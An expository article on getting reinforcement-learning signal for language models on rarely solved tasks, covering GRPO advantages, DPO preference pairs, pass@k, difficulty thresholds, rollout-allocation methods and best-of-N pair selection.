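# Obtaining training signal for tasks a language model rarely solves

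## How a model learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. Developers apply it to a model that has already learned to predict text, and they use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The model produces its own examples, so the method doesn't require a library of good solutions, but some of the model's attempts must be good. When nearly every attempt at a task fails, the scores are nearly all the same and provide little information about how to change the model. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by changing different parts of the process, such as sampling more attempts, scoring them differently, adding easier tasks, supplying part of a solution, and having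 copies of a model debate each other.

### One training step

A language model might be trained on a competition mathematics problem whose answer is an integer. The model, called the *policy*, assigns a probability to every possible response to that prompt. The training program randomly draws several complete attempts, or *rollouts*, from the policy. The rollouts differ, sometimes by an arithmetic slip and sometimes in the whole approach. Those drawn for one prompt in one training step make up a *group*. A group conventionally has eight or 16 rollouts, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026).

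A *verifier* then checks each rollout. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one, and for code, it runs a set of tests. The usual score is an *outcome reward*, which is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning.

The next step turns rewards into an update. A common way to do this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, with groups of 64. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well an attempt will score, and measures the attempt against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. How far a rollout lands above or below the baseline is its *advantage*:

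$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards.

Suppose two rollouts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. With $c$ correct rollouts out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{c(G-c)}/G$, which is $\sqrt{12}/8$ here, or about 0.43. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

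The optimizer now adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens (words or pieces of words) in correct rollouts become more likely and those in wrong rollouts become less likely. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so false starts in a correct solution become more likely along with the steps that mattered. A clipping rule limits each update, and *DeepSeekMath* adds a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model. The loop then repeats with rollouts from the slightly changed policy.

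In GRPO, the advantage compares a rollout only with other rollouts on the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods.

The division by the standard deviation is optional, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removes it as a source of bias. Bay and Yearick worked out that, when every reward is 0 or 1, the strength of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation with the division and to the square of the standard deviation without it. A group with one success in eight therefore gets an update 66% as strong as that of an evenly split group with the division, but only 44% as strong without it, so the division favours hard problems. In a simulation of 6,000 prompts, the hardest quarter ended at a mean success rate of 0.99 with the division and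 0.88 without it. The simulation treated each prompt as a single adjustable probability and involved no language model, so it illustrates the algebra but doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice.

Neither version rescues a group in which all eight rollouts fail, since every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

### Preference pairs

No test suite can check a summary or a piece of advice, so developers ask a person or another model which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The chosen and rejected responses form a *preference pair*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) points out that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

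The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward one point higher gives 73%. A *reward model* is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it to score the chosen responses above the rejected ones, and it can then replace the verifier in the loop above.

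Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. For one pair, with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this training, and $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the policy to that reference. In words: work out how much more likely each response has become relative to the reference, subtract the rejected response's figure from the chosen one's, and make the loss large when the gap is small or negative. Each update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest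 on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

The Bradley-Terry model and DPO both depend on differences between the two responses in a pair. Adding ten points to both rewards in the Bradley-Terry model leaves the predicted preference unchanged. If the two responses in a DPO pair are identical, their terms cancel and the pair produces no update. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), which studies pairs made from the best and worst of several samples, discards such identical pairs at the outset.

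Preference pairs can provide training signal when outcome rewards do not. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 gives all wrong answers the same score, so in a group of eight failures every answer has an advantage of zero. A person may still prefer one wrong answer to another, perhaps because it got further before making a mistake, and those two answers can form a usable preference pair.

The source of the responses also matters. Data from the policy itself are *on-policy*, and data from anywhere else, such as an older copy of the model or a human writer, are *off-policy*. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two by fine-tuning a model on correct answers sampled from either its current version or its initial one. The choice made little difference early in training. Later, when the two versions differed more, training on the current version's answers gave clearly better results on both benchmarks.

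### Success rates and pass@k

The *success rate* $p$ is the probability that a single rollout on a given problem is correct. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent rollouts is correct. All $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the measure on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The paper shows three example problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, eight rollouts would almost certainly solve the first problem, and would solve the second 77% of the time and the third 4% of the time. With 100 rollouts, the chance of solving the third rises to 39%. Across all 164 problems in the test, Codex solved 28.8% with one rollout per problem and 70.2% with 100.

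Researchers don't know $p$ exactly, so they estimate pass@k from a finite number of rollouts. Substituting the observed fraction of successes for $p$ in the formula gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n \geq k$ rollouts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which is the fraction of size-$k$ subsets of the $n$ rollouts that contain at least one success.

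### Which problems count as hard

In this field, a *hard problem* is one that the starting model never or almost never solves. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), whose method *POPE* gives the model part of a known solution during training, call a problem hard if its estimated pass@k is close to zero for a sufficiently large $k$. In their experiments, a problem counted as hard only if Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, found no correct answer in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Zhu and Han (2026) use 64 attempts in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, and *sGPO* (2026) labels a problem unsolved after eight failed attempts.

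A run of failures only loosely bounds the model's success rate, and the bound differs widely between these thresholds. A model that solves a problem 2.3% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of failing 128 times in a row. The chance is the same for 64 failures at a success rate of 4.6%, and for eight failures at 31%. A set of problems "unsolved" in eight attempts can therefore include some that the model solves almost a third of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise notes that a problem may be solvable within 256 samples and still show no success in eight training rollouts.

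Even the strict filters let some solvable problems through. On the hard set that Qu and colleagues built, the untrained model scored 0.57% at pass@1 and 7.42% at pass@16. Zhu and Han found a pass@8 of 2.2% when they resampled their own set. So "no success in 128 attempts" does not mean $p = 0$, and a claim that training let a model solve problems it previously could not needs a comparison with how the old model would have done with more attempts.

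A rollout also scores zero if it reaches the token limit before giving an answer. Qu and colleagues warn that a short limit therefore makes easy problems look hard. They found that training on such problems often goes smoothly, because the model learns to compress its reasoning and doesn't need a new approach. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) measured the effect of the limit with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Raising it from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems that counted as hard from 33.1% to 10.6%, with the same model and problems.

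Changing the model also changes which problems are never solved, sometimes solved or always solved. The same work took 15,470 problems that a second model, GPT-5-nano, did not solve every time, and gave them to gpt-oss-120b with eight rollouts each and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Of these problems, 32.3% moved to a different class.

Hard problems can make up a large part of the training data. *DAPO* (2025) introduced DAPO-MATH-17K, a training set of about 17,000 mathematics problems from various sources. The answers are all integers, as *LSPO* (2025) describes, so they are simple to check automatically. When Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the set with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model solved fewer than half of the problems in 32 attempts at each. Some of those failures were probably solutions cut short by the limit, given how much it mattered for gpt-oss-120b.

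Other combinations of model and data give much lower figures. Zhu and Han counted 147 hard problems among 2,000, or about 7%, for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the 215,608 Big-Math problems that Bay and Yearick analysed. The smallest of these three models does not have the highest share of hard problems, which suggests that the choice of problems and the limits on each attempt matter at least as much as the model's size.

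### Hard to solve and hard to judge

Tasks can be hard to solve, hard to check, or both. A model may fail a problem with an integer answer a hundred times, but anyone with the answer key can see that each attempt is wrong. An expert, though, might need days to decide which of eight fluent assessments of a proposed law is right, if any is, even though a model can write all eight in a few minutes. A long proof of an open conjecture, written in ordinary prose, is hard both to produce and to check.

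When a task is hard to solve, all the rewards are zero and the model doesn't change. When responses are hard to judge, a *judge* (a person or model that scores responses without a verifier) still gives them different scores. Those differences may come from the judge's own mistakes, but the model still learns from them. Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. If a judge scores eight responses between 7.0 and 7.1 out of ten, the advantages are as large as if the same pattern of scores had ranged from 2 to 9.

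Theoretical work on preference pairs tends to assume that this problem does not arise. Pukdee and colleagues note that in practice people, reward models or other language models pick the preferred response, but they analyse an idealised case in which a true ranking exists and the judge always identifies the best candidate. This simplification is reasonable for studying how to build the pairs, but it is in doubt when the answers are hard to judge.

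Extra samples, hints and partial solutions can make successes more frequent, but they require a way to recognise a success. Debate among copies of a model may also help when a judge cannot check an answer directly, because the judge may still be able to see which side's argument withstands criticism from an equally capable opponent.

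## Why rare success leaves little to learn from, and what more sampling costs

GRPO can learn from a prompt only when its group contains at least one correct rollout and at least one wrong one. Suppose the policy solves a problem with success rate $p$ and the trainer samples $n$ independent rollouts. All $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and all $n$ succeed with probability $p^n$. Those are the only two outcomes in which every reward is the same, so the chance of a mixed group is

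$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - (1-p)^n - p^n.$$

On a hard problem the last term is negligible. At $p = 0.1$ and $n = 8$ it is one in a hundred million, so the chance of a mixed group is almost identical to pass@8.

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 40.1% |

When the success rate $p$ is small, the chance that a group of $n$ rollouts is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, is roughly $n$ times $p$ until it gets near a half. A problem with a tenth of the success rate therefore needs about ten times as many rollouts for the same chance. With groups of eight, a problem with a success rate of 0.001 produces, on average, about one mixed group in 125.

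Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, measured how often a prompt's rollouts all failed or all succeeded while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-MATH-17K, with 256 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The share of prompts with only failures peaked near 95% early in training. The model then improved, but the share of rollouts that contributed to an update stayed below 60% throughout the run. After 600 steps, about 20% of prompts still produced only failures, and the share with only successes had risen to 40%.

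### What one success costs

The first success takes $1/p$ rollouts on average, counting the success itself. A mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, takes barely longer because failures are plentiful. Li and colleagues give its average as $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$, which is about 100 rollouts at $p = 0.01$. The average is a poor guide for planning, though, because the first 100 rollouts at that rate all fail about 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the trainer needs $n$ rollouts, where $n$ is the smallest integer for which $(1-p)^n \leq 0.05$.

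| Success rate | Rollouts per success, on average | Tokens | Rollouts for a 95% chance | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 160,000 | 29 | 464,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.6 million | 299 | 4.8 million |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 16 million | 2,995 | 47.9 million |

The token figures assume that every rollout uses 16,000 tokens, the limit that Qu and colleagues set when they measured how much of DAPO-MATH-17K their model could solve. An ordinary training step with 256 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt uses 2,048 rollouts, or 32.8 million tokens at that length. A 95% chance of at least one success on a single problem at $p = 0.001$ takes almost one and a half times as many tokens as that step.

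GRPO also samples fresh rollouts from the current policy each time it returns to a task, so unless the first success raised $p$ noticeably, the second takes just as long to find. Generation is already the slow part of training because the model produces its tokens one after another. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an account of runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) reports that generation usually took the large majority of each step's time.

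### One success among many failures

Finding a success doesn't settle the matter, because the resulting update rests on very little evidence. With one correct rollout in a group of $n$, the mean reward is $1/n$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n-1}/n$. The advantage of the correct rollout is then

$$\frac{1 - 1/n}{\sqrt{n-1}/n} = \sqrt{n-1}.$$

The only success in a group has an advantage of 2.6 if the group has eight attempts, 7.9 if it has 64 and 22.6 if it has 512. In the group of 64, each failure has an advantage of −0.13.

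*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) proves that the squared advantages in a mixed group add up to the same total whether the group has one success or an even split. But with only one success, that total is distributed much less evenly. In a group of 64 rollouts, the one success accounts for 63/64 of it.

If eight of the 64 rollouts were correct, each correct rollout would have an advantage of 2.6, and a quirk found in only one of them would get an eighth of the positive weight. With a single success, every quirk of that rollout gets all of the positive weight. The rollout may also have reached the right integer by a guess or by two errors that cancelled out, and it would still get the same outcome reward as a sound derivation.

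Larger groups help only partly. With a success rate of $p = 0.001$ and a group size of $n = 512$, a group contains about half a success on average, and 77% of the groups with any success have exactly one.

### Runs that never earn a reward

Verma describes a first attempt at reinforcement learning in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The verifier was an exact check and the task was far beyond the base model, so every rollout in every group failed. The run used computing time without changing what the model could do. Verma fixed this by starting with an easier task and moving to gradually harder ones. Verma now checks before training that some groups contain both successes and failures, and decides in advance how many steps without a reward will end a run. Verma names neither the model nor the task in the book, so nobody else can check how hard the task was.

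A later run in the same book shows how a flat reward can mislead. A 32-billion-parameter model was training on competition mathematics with eight attempts per prompt, and about 70% of its steps had zero reward and zero loss. Verma had drafted the instruction to stop the run before looking at the remaining steps, where the mean reward was 0.48 and the model was learning steadily. The average reward hid this, but the fraction of groups with identical rewards, split into all-wrong and all-correct groups, would have shown it.

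Zero reward can also result from a token limit that is too low. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, Verma's first version cut off every rollout at 256 tokens, before the model could finish an answer. More sampling at that limit would not have found a success. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the truncation rate fell to about 3%, and the reward eventually reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

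### Why zero in eight does not mean unsolvable

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* gives the example of a problem that a model solves in 5% of attempts. Every rollout fails in 66.3% of groups of 8, 44.0% of groups of 16, and 19.4% of groups of 32. With 256 attempts, the model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once (pass@256 is 0.999998).

Pass@256 also determines the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail. Eight failures have probability $(1-p)^8$ and 256 failures have probability $(1-p)^{256}$, so the chance is $(1 - \text{pass@}256)^{1/32}$. If the model has an even chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts, a group of eight will be all wrong 97.9% of the time. At a pass@256 of 99%, the figure is still 86.6%. A trainer that permanently removes every problem with no success in eight attempts will therefore throw out many that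 the model can already solve with enough attempts.

The same work argues that training can raise pass@256 most on these zero-success problems. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 is already within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Raising its success rate per attempt, $p$, further makes the model more reliable but doesn't add to the set of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. The slope of pass@k with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which for $k = 256$ is 256 at $p = 0$ and about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ at $p = 1/8$.

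To test the argument, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 problems of the MATH training set and let only one class of problem update the model. Training only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the untrained model's level on two benchmarks, while training on all the problems lowered it on the harder benchmarks. The researchers could not use GRPO for this test because it gives every answer zero advantage when the whole group is wrong. Instead, they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting a group average, which made the sampled wrong answers less likely.

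They then weighted each problem by how much improvement on it could still raise pass@k. Problems with no success received about 67% of the weight, those with one success 23%, and those with four or more none. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, pass@256 was 63.3% with this weighting, 53.3% for the untrained model and 46.7% for GRPO. The gain over the untrained model amounts to three problems. On the larger OlympiadBench set, the weighted model only matched the untrained model's 78.5%, and its pass@1 was 37.1%, below GRPO's 39.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run on a 7B model. The results support keeping zero-success problems in the training set, but they are weak evidence of how much this helps.

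### Discarding uniform groups

Most developers have a fixed amount of computing power, so they have to decide how to divide a limited number of rollouts. DAPO, the project behind the 17,000-problem training set, uses *dynamic sampling*. The trainer generates groups of rollouts, discards those in which all rewards are equal, and samples more prompts until it has enough mixed groups for an update.

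Sha and colleagues measured how much extra generation dynamic sampling requires. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 MATH problems for 60 steps, with eight mixed groups of eight rollouts in each update and at most four rounds of refilling. On average over three runs, the trainer generated 8,256 rollouts and used 3,840. Of the unused rollouts, 3,325 were in uniform groups and 1,091 were in surplus mixed groups from the last refill. The trained model scored 60.5% on a 500-problem test set. Plain uniform sampling, which generated 3,840 rollouts and used them all whether or not their groups were mixed, reached 54.5%. Dynamic sampling therefore scored six points higher but generated a little over twice as many rollouts.

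With filtering, every update contains only groups with a signal, but hard problems contribute no more than before. The trainer discards all-wrong groups along with all-correct ones, after spending compute to generate them. Li and colleagues object to filtering because the model has the most left to learn from the 20% of prompts that still fail late in training. Keeping only the best and worst rollouts of a group has a similar limitation, since it reduces the work of the update but not the work of generating samples.

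### Predicting difficulty before sampling

*ThinkPrior* is designed to screen out problems likely to produce uniform groups before the policy attempts them. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in the main experiments, answers every training problem 16 times, and a verifier marks the answers. The success fraction counts as only four observations of the policy itself, because the two models differ. The method then computes each problem's chance of producing a mixed group, averaged over the remaining uncertainty about $p$, and trains the policy on the problems with the highest chance. The policy's own results update the estimates during training.

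Suppose the smaller model solves a problem four times in 16. If the policy's success rate were known to be 0.25, a group of eight would be mixed 90% of the time. But with only four observations' worth of evidence, the rate is much less certain, and averaging over the possible rates lowers the score to 72%. A problem that the smaller model fails all 16 times scores about 0.1% and goes to the bottom of the list.

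Over 16 runs per method, Sha and colleagues' method produced 55% fewer uniform groups in the first ten steps than the same selection rule started with no information. Adding the method to dynamic sampling cut the number of rollouts generated by 10.6%, from 8,256 to 7,381, with the same 60.5% accuracy on the test set. Estimated generation time fell from 1.87 to 1.68 GPU-hours. On OlympiadBench, however, the combination scored 20.0%, compared with 24.4% for dynamic sampling alone, though three runs are too few to put much weight on that gap.

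Producing the estimates took 4,000 responses from the smaller model, while using them reduced the number of policy responses by about 875 per training run. If both kinds of response take the same compute, at least five runs must share the estimates to save compute overall. Fewer runs are enough if the smaller model's responses take less. The ranking also contains errors. Of the 76 problems on which the policy was most likely to produce mixed groups, 21 had an initial score near zero because the smaller model had solved them either every time or never. Most of the 76 still entered training within 30 steps.

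This approach saves computing power on the hardest problems mainly by skipping them. It is a poor way to learn from them unless the policy later improves enough on related problems to start solving them.

### Giving hard prompts more rollouts

Other methods keep the total number of rollouts fixed and vary the number per prompt. *Knapsack RL* takes its name from the classic puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. The value of giving a prompt $N$ rollouts is the chance of a mixed group times an estimate of how much one update would raise the success rate:

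$$\text{Value}(N, p) = \left[1 - p^N - (1-p)^N\right] \times p(1-p)^2.$$

The second factor is largest at $p = 1/3$. The trainer takes each prompt's success rate from the previous pass through the data and chooses group sizes, within bounds such as 2 and 128, to maximize total value. By this formula, 16 rollouts on a problem with a success rate of 0.19 are worth about as much as four on a problem with a success rate of 0.35.

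Li and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. The share of rollouts that contributed to an update rose by 20–40%, and average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by two to four points. Some problems received as many as 93 rollouts. They estimate that uniform allocation would have needed about twice the computing power to match these results.

An independent comparison in *CERO* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable to Knapsack RL. They trained models with GRPO, Knapsack RL and their own method, using the same 256,000 rollouts for each on half of DAPO-MATH-17K. Knapsack RL beat GRPO by about 1.5 points on two models but scored 0.7 points below it on a third, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

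CERO keeps every group at eight rollouts but chooses which prompts to visit and how many rollouts to use at each stage of training. Each prompt has a priority, which depends on how varied its rewards are likely to be and how often the trainer has already visited it. A prompt receives a group only if its priority exceeds a shared threshold, which rises when training uses rollouts faster than the average rate. With the same number of rollouts, CERO's average scores were 2.6, 2.1 and 1.6 points higher than GRPO's on the three models. On the 1.5B model, 57.3% of CERO's groups were mixed, compared with 52.7% when Zong and colleagues kept the same rollout schedule but assigned the groups to random prompts.

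Those gains come mostly from problems of medium difficulty. CERO chose problems with predicted success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 about 1.7 times as often as random selection would have, and problems at either extreme 0.65 times as often.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, push the budget much further towards hard problems. They start from MaxRL, a training method that aims to raise the average logarithm of the success rate and so puts extra emphasis on problems with low $p$. With $N$ rollouts, the expected MaxRL update for a prompt shrinks by a factor of $1 - (1-p)^{N-1}$. At $N = 16$, a problem with $p = 0.1$ keeps 79% of its intended update and one with $p = 0.01$ keeps only 14%. SERA equalises these factors across the batch by setting

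$$N = 1 + \frac{c}{-\log(1-p)},$$

where $c$ is a constant that makes the total match the budget. For small $p$ this is close to $1 + c/p$, so halving the success rate roughly doubles the number of rollouts, up to a fixed maximum. The method also rescales the updates so that prompts with more rollouts don't count for more. Reinforce-Ada, a related method, likewise derives its sampling rule from a nonlinear training objective, according to Chen and colleagues.

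Training SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, on grade-school mathematics with SERA instead of MaxRL raised pass@256 from 72.2% to 77.3% but barely changed pass@1, which went from 32.6% to 33.0%. Training used an average of 16 rollouts per prompt and a maximum of 64. On Qwen3-4B, SERA raised pass@512 by eight points over MaxRL on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult competition problems. SERA used as many rollouts as MaxRL in both cases, so it improved coverage without more sampling. However, SmolLM2 had a pass@256 of 84.4% before training, so SERA recovered less than half of the coverage lost with MaxRL. Other methods use pass@k as the training objective, which requires changing the reward but not the allocation of rollouts.

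### Where reallocation stops helping

All these rules work best when a success is uncommon but still likely to appear within the largest group allowed. With a maximum of 128 rollouts, the chance of at least one success exceeds 50% only when $p$ is above about 0.54%. With SERA's maximum of 64 in the SmolLM2 experiment, that threshold is about 1.1%. The hard set that Qu and colleagues assembled had an average pass@1 of 0.57%, so a typical problem there is near or below these thresholds.

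Methods for allocating rollouts can give low priority to problems the model rarely solves. In Knapsack RL, 128 rollouts at a success rate of $p = 0.001$ have about a thousandth of the value of four rollouts at $p = 0.35$. SERA would assign very large groups as $p$ approaches zero, so Chen and colleagues added a safeguard that ranks prompts by their chance of producing both successes and failures in a group of the maximum size. Prompts that rank too low can receive no rollouts.

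Estimating $p$ is difficult in the same range. A method that relies on past rollouts has the same record of failures for a problem with a success rate of 0.001 as for one the model cannot solve at all. Telling them apart takes thousands of samples, and allocation was supposed to avoid that much sampling.

The total rollout budget also limits what any allocation can achieve. Using an entire 2,048-rollout step on one problem at $p = 0.001$ still leaves a 13% chance of no success. If a fifth of the 256 prompts in a batch were that hard, getting one success on each would take about 51,000 rollouts on average, or 25 full steps with no rollouts left for the other prompts. If $p$ is exactly zero, no number of rollouts will produce a success.

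## Choosing the best and worst of many samples

When a trainer samples dozens of responses to a prompt, the differences among them can provide a training signal even if successes are rare. Usually, the policy generates $N$ responses to one prompt, and a reward model, judge or verifier scores each one. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen response in a preference pair, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. After repeating this over thousands of prompts, the trainer uses the pairs to fit a reward model or to run DPO on the policy.

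The procedure grew out of rejection sampling, in which developers sample several responses, keep the best one and fine-tune the model on it as if a person had written it. Repeating this with the improved model is often called expert iteration. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *RS-DPO* that Meta's developers ran several rounds of rejection sampling on Llama 2 before using PPO. They object that the method trains the model only on the best response and wastes the others.

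In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used both the best and worst responses to train reward models. They trained a preference model on half of a set of human comparisons and used it to pick the best and worst of 64 responses to each new prompt. They then trained a second reward model on an equal mixture of human and synthetic pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, adding the synthetic pairs raised agreement with held-out human judgements from 70.9% to 72.5%. Pairing the best response with a random one lowered agreement to 69.5%, and labelling just two samples per prompt lowered it to 70.2%. When a model labels its own training pairs, a wide gap between the two responses makes the label less likely to be backwards.

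Pace and colleagues also prove that if the scorer's estimated probability that one response beats another is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every pair, then as $N$ grows, the label is correct with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that probability is at least 80%. The proof assumes that the scorer is equally reliable on the strangest responses found by sampling heavily. It also assumes that the true order of some pair of responses is practically certain. No such pair exists if the policy's answers to a hard problem are all equally useless.

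Khaki and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs, and kept every pair whose score gap exceeded a threshold. They compared this with simpler rules on Llama-2-7B, using AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares the model's responses with those of an older model. The starting model won 60.2% of comparisons, and so did a model fine-tuned only on the best responses. Training on pairs of the best and a random response gave 70.0%, pairs of the best and worst gave 72.5%, and the threshold method gave between 73.8% and 79.7%. But the threshold method had up to six times as many pairs. With equal numbers of pairs, it scored 5.37 out of ten on a second test, MT-Bench, against 5.34 for best-against-worst pairs. The evidence for including a rejected response is therefore clearer than the evidence for using a threshold.

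### How the gap grows with N

Suppose the scores of a policy's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The table gives the expected highest and lowest of $N$ independent scores.

| Samples | Expected best | Expected worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | μ + 1.42σ | μ − 1.42σ | 2.85σ |
| 64 | μ + 2.34σ | μ − 2.34σ | 4.69σ |
| 200 | μ + 2.75σ | μ − 2.75σ | 5.49σ |

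Taking 25 times as many samples (200 instead of 8) doesn't quite double the expected gap between the best and worst. A common approximation for this gap, $2\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, is too high at these sample sizes, giving 6.5σ for 200 samples.

Real scores can be skewed or clustered, and outcome rewards are never normally distributed. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, the gap between the best and worst samples is 0 until the first success and 1 afterwards, so further sampling cannot widen it.

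### Why the widest gap may not train best

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether drawing more samples per prompt improves preference pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They sampled responses from versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, scored them with an existing reward model and trained on the pairs with DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. None of the other three improved steadily up to 200 samples either.

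They then drew 200 samples per prompt and picked seven: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. Each of the 21 possible pairings gave a separate dataset, and they trained four starting models on each, for a total of 84 policies. Pairs at $\mu + 2\sigma$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$ did best in most cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.2% with these pairs and 43.1% with the highest and lowest samples. A smaller set of runs with 400 samples per prompt shows which sample in the pair mattered more.

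| Chosen | Rejected | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Lowest | 42.0% |
| Highest | μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| Highest | μ | 48.2% |
| Highest | μ + 2σ | 28.4% |
| μ + 2σ | μ − 2σ | 50.7% |
| μ + 2σ | Lowest | 39.4% |

Using a response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ as the rejected one, instead of the lowest, gains 7 points when the chosen response is the highest and 11 when it is at $\mu + 2\sigma$. Even an average response works well as the rejected one. But if both responses are very good, the policy learns little.

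Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They say a very large reward gap saturates the loss, and training then fits outliers. However, the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two responses, not on the scorer's reward gap. The two models are identical at the start of training, so every pair then has the same weight regardless of its scores. A wide gap can still do harm indirectly. If the worst of 200 responses is obviously broken, the policy quickly learns to tell it from a good one and then learns little more from the pair. Highest-against-lowest pairs had the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss the researchers plotted, which fits this explanation.

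In practice, they recommend pairing the highest-scoring of all $N$ responses with the lowest-scoring of five random ones. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but under a normal distribution its expected score is only $\mu - 1.16\sigma$. The rule probably works because it avoids the very lowest-scoring responses. Performance rose as the number of samples increased to 200 on three models, but dipped slightly after 100 on the fourth.

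The gains are modest for the extra sampling. Using 400 samples gave 49.1%, about one point above the 48.2% that an earlier group reported for DPO on the same model with five samples. The main test used open-ended instructions, so it is uncertain whether $\mu \pm 2\sigma$ is the right choice for difficult mathematics.

### What reward the pairs teach

Pukdee and colleagues worked out which reward function a Bradley-Terry model learns from best-of-$N$ pairs. Let $F(y)$ be the fraction of the policy's responses that are no better than $y$. If there are no ties and each single response is improbable, their result simplifies to

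$$r_{\text{random}}(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y), \qquad r_{\text{worst}}(y) \approx (N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)},$$

plus a constant for each prompt. The first formula applies to best-against-random pairs and the second to best-against-worst. Both rewards keep the true order of the responses but depend only on their rank, so the reward model learns how unusual a response is for this policy, whatever its absolute quality.

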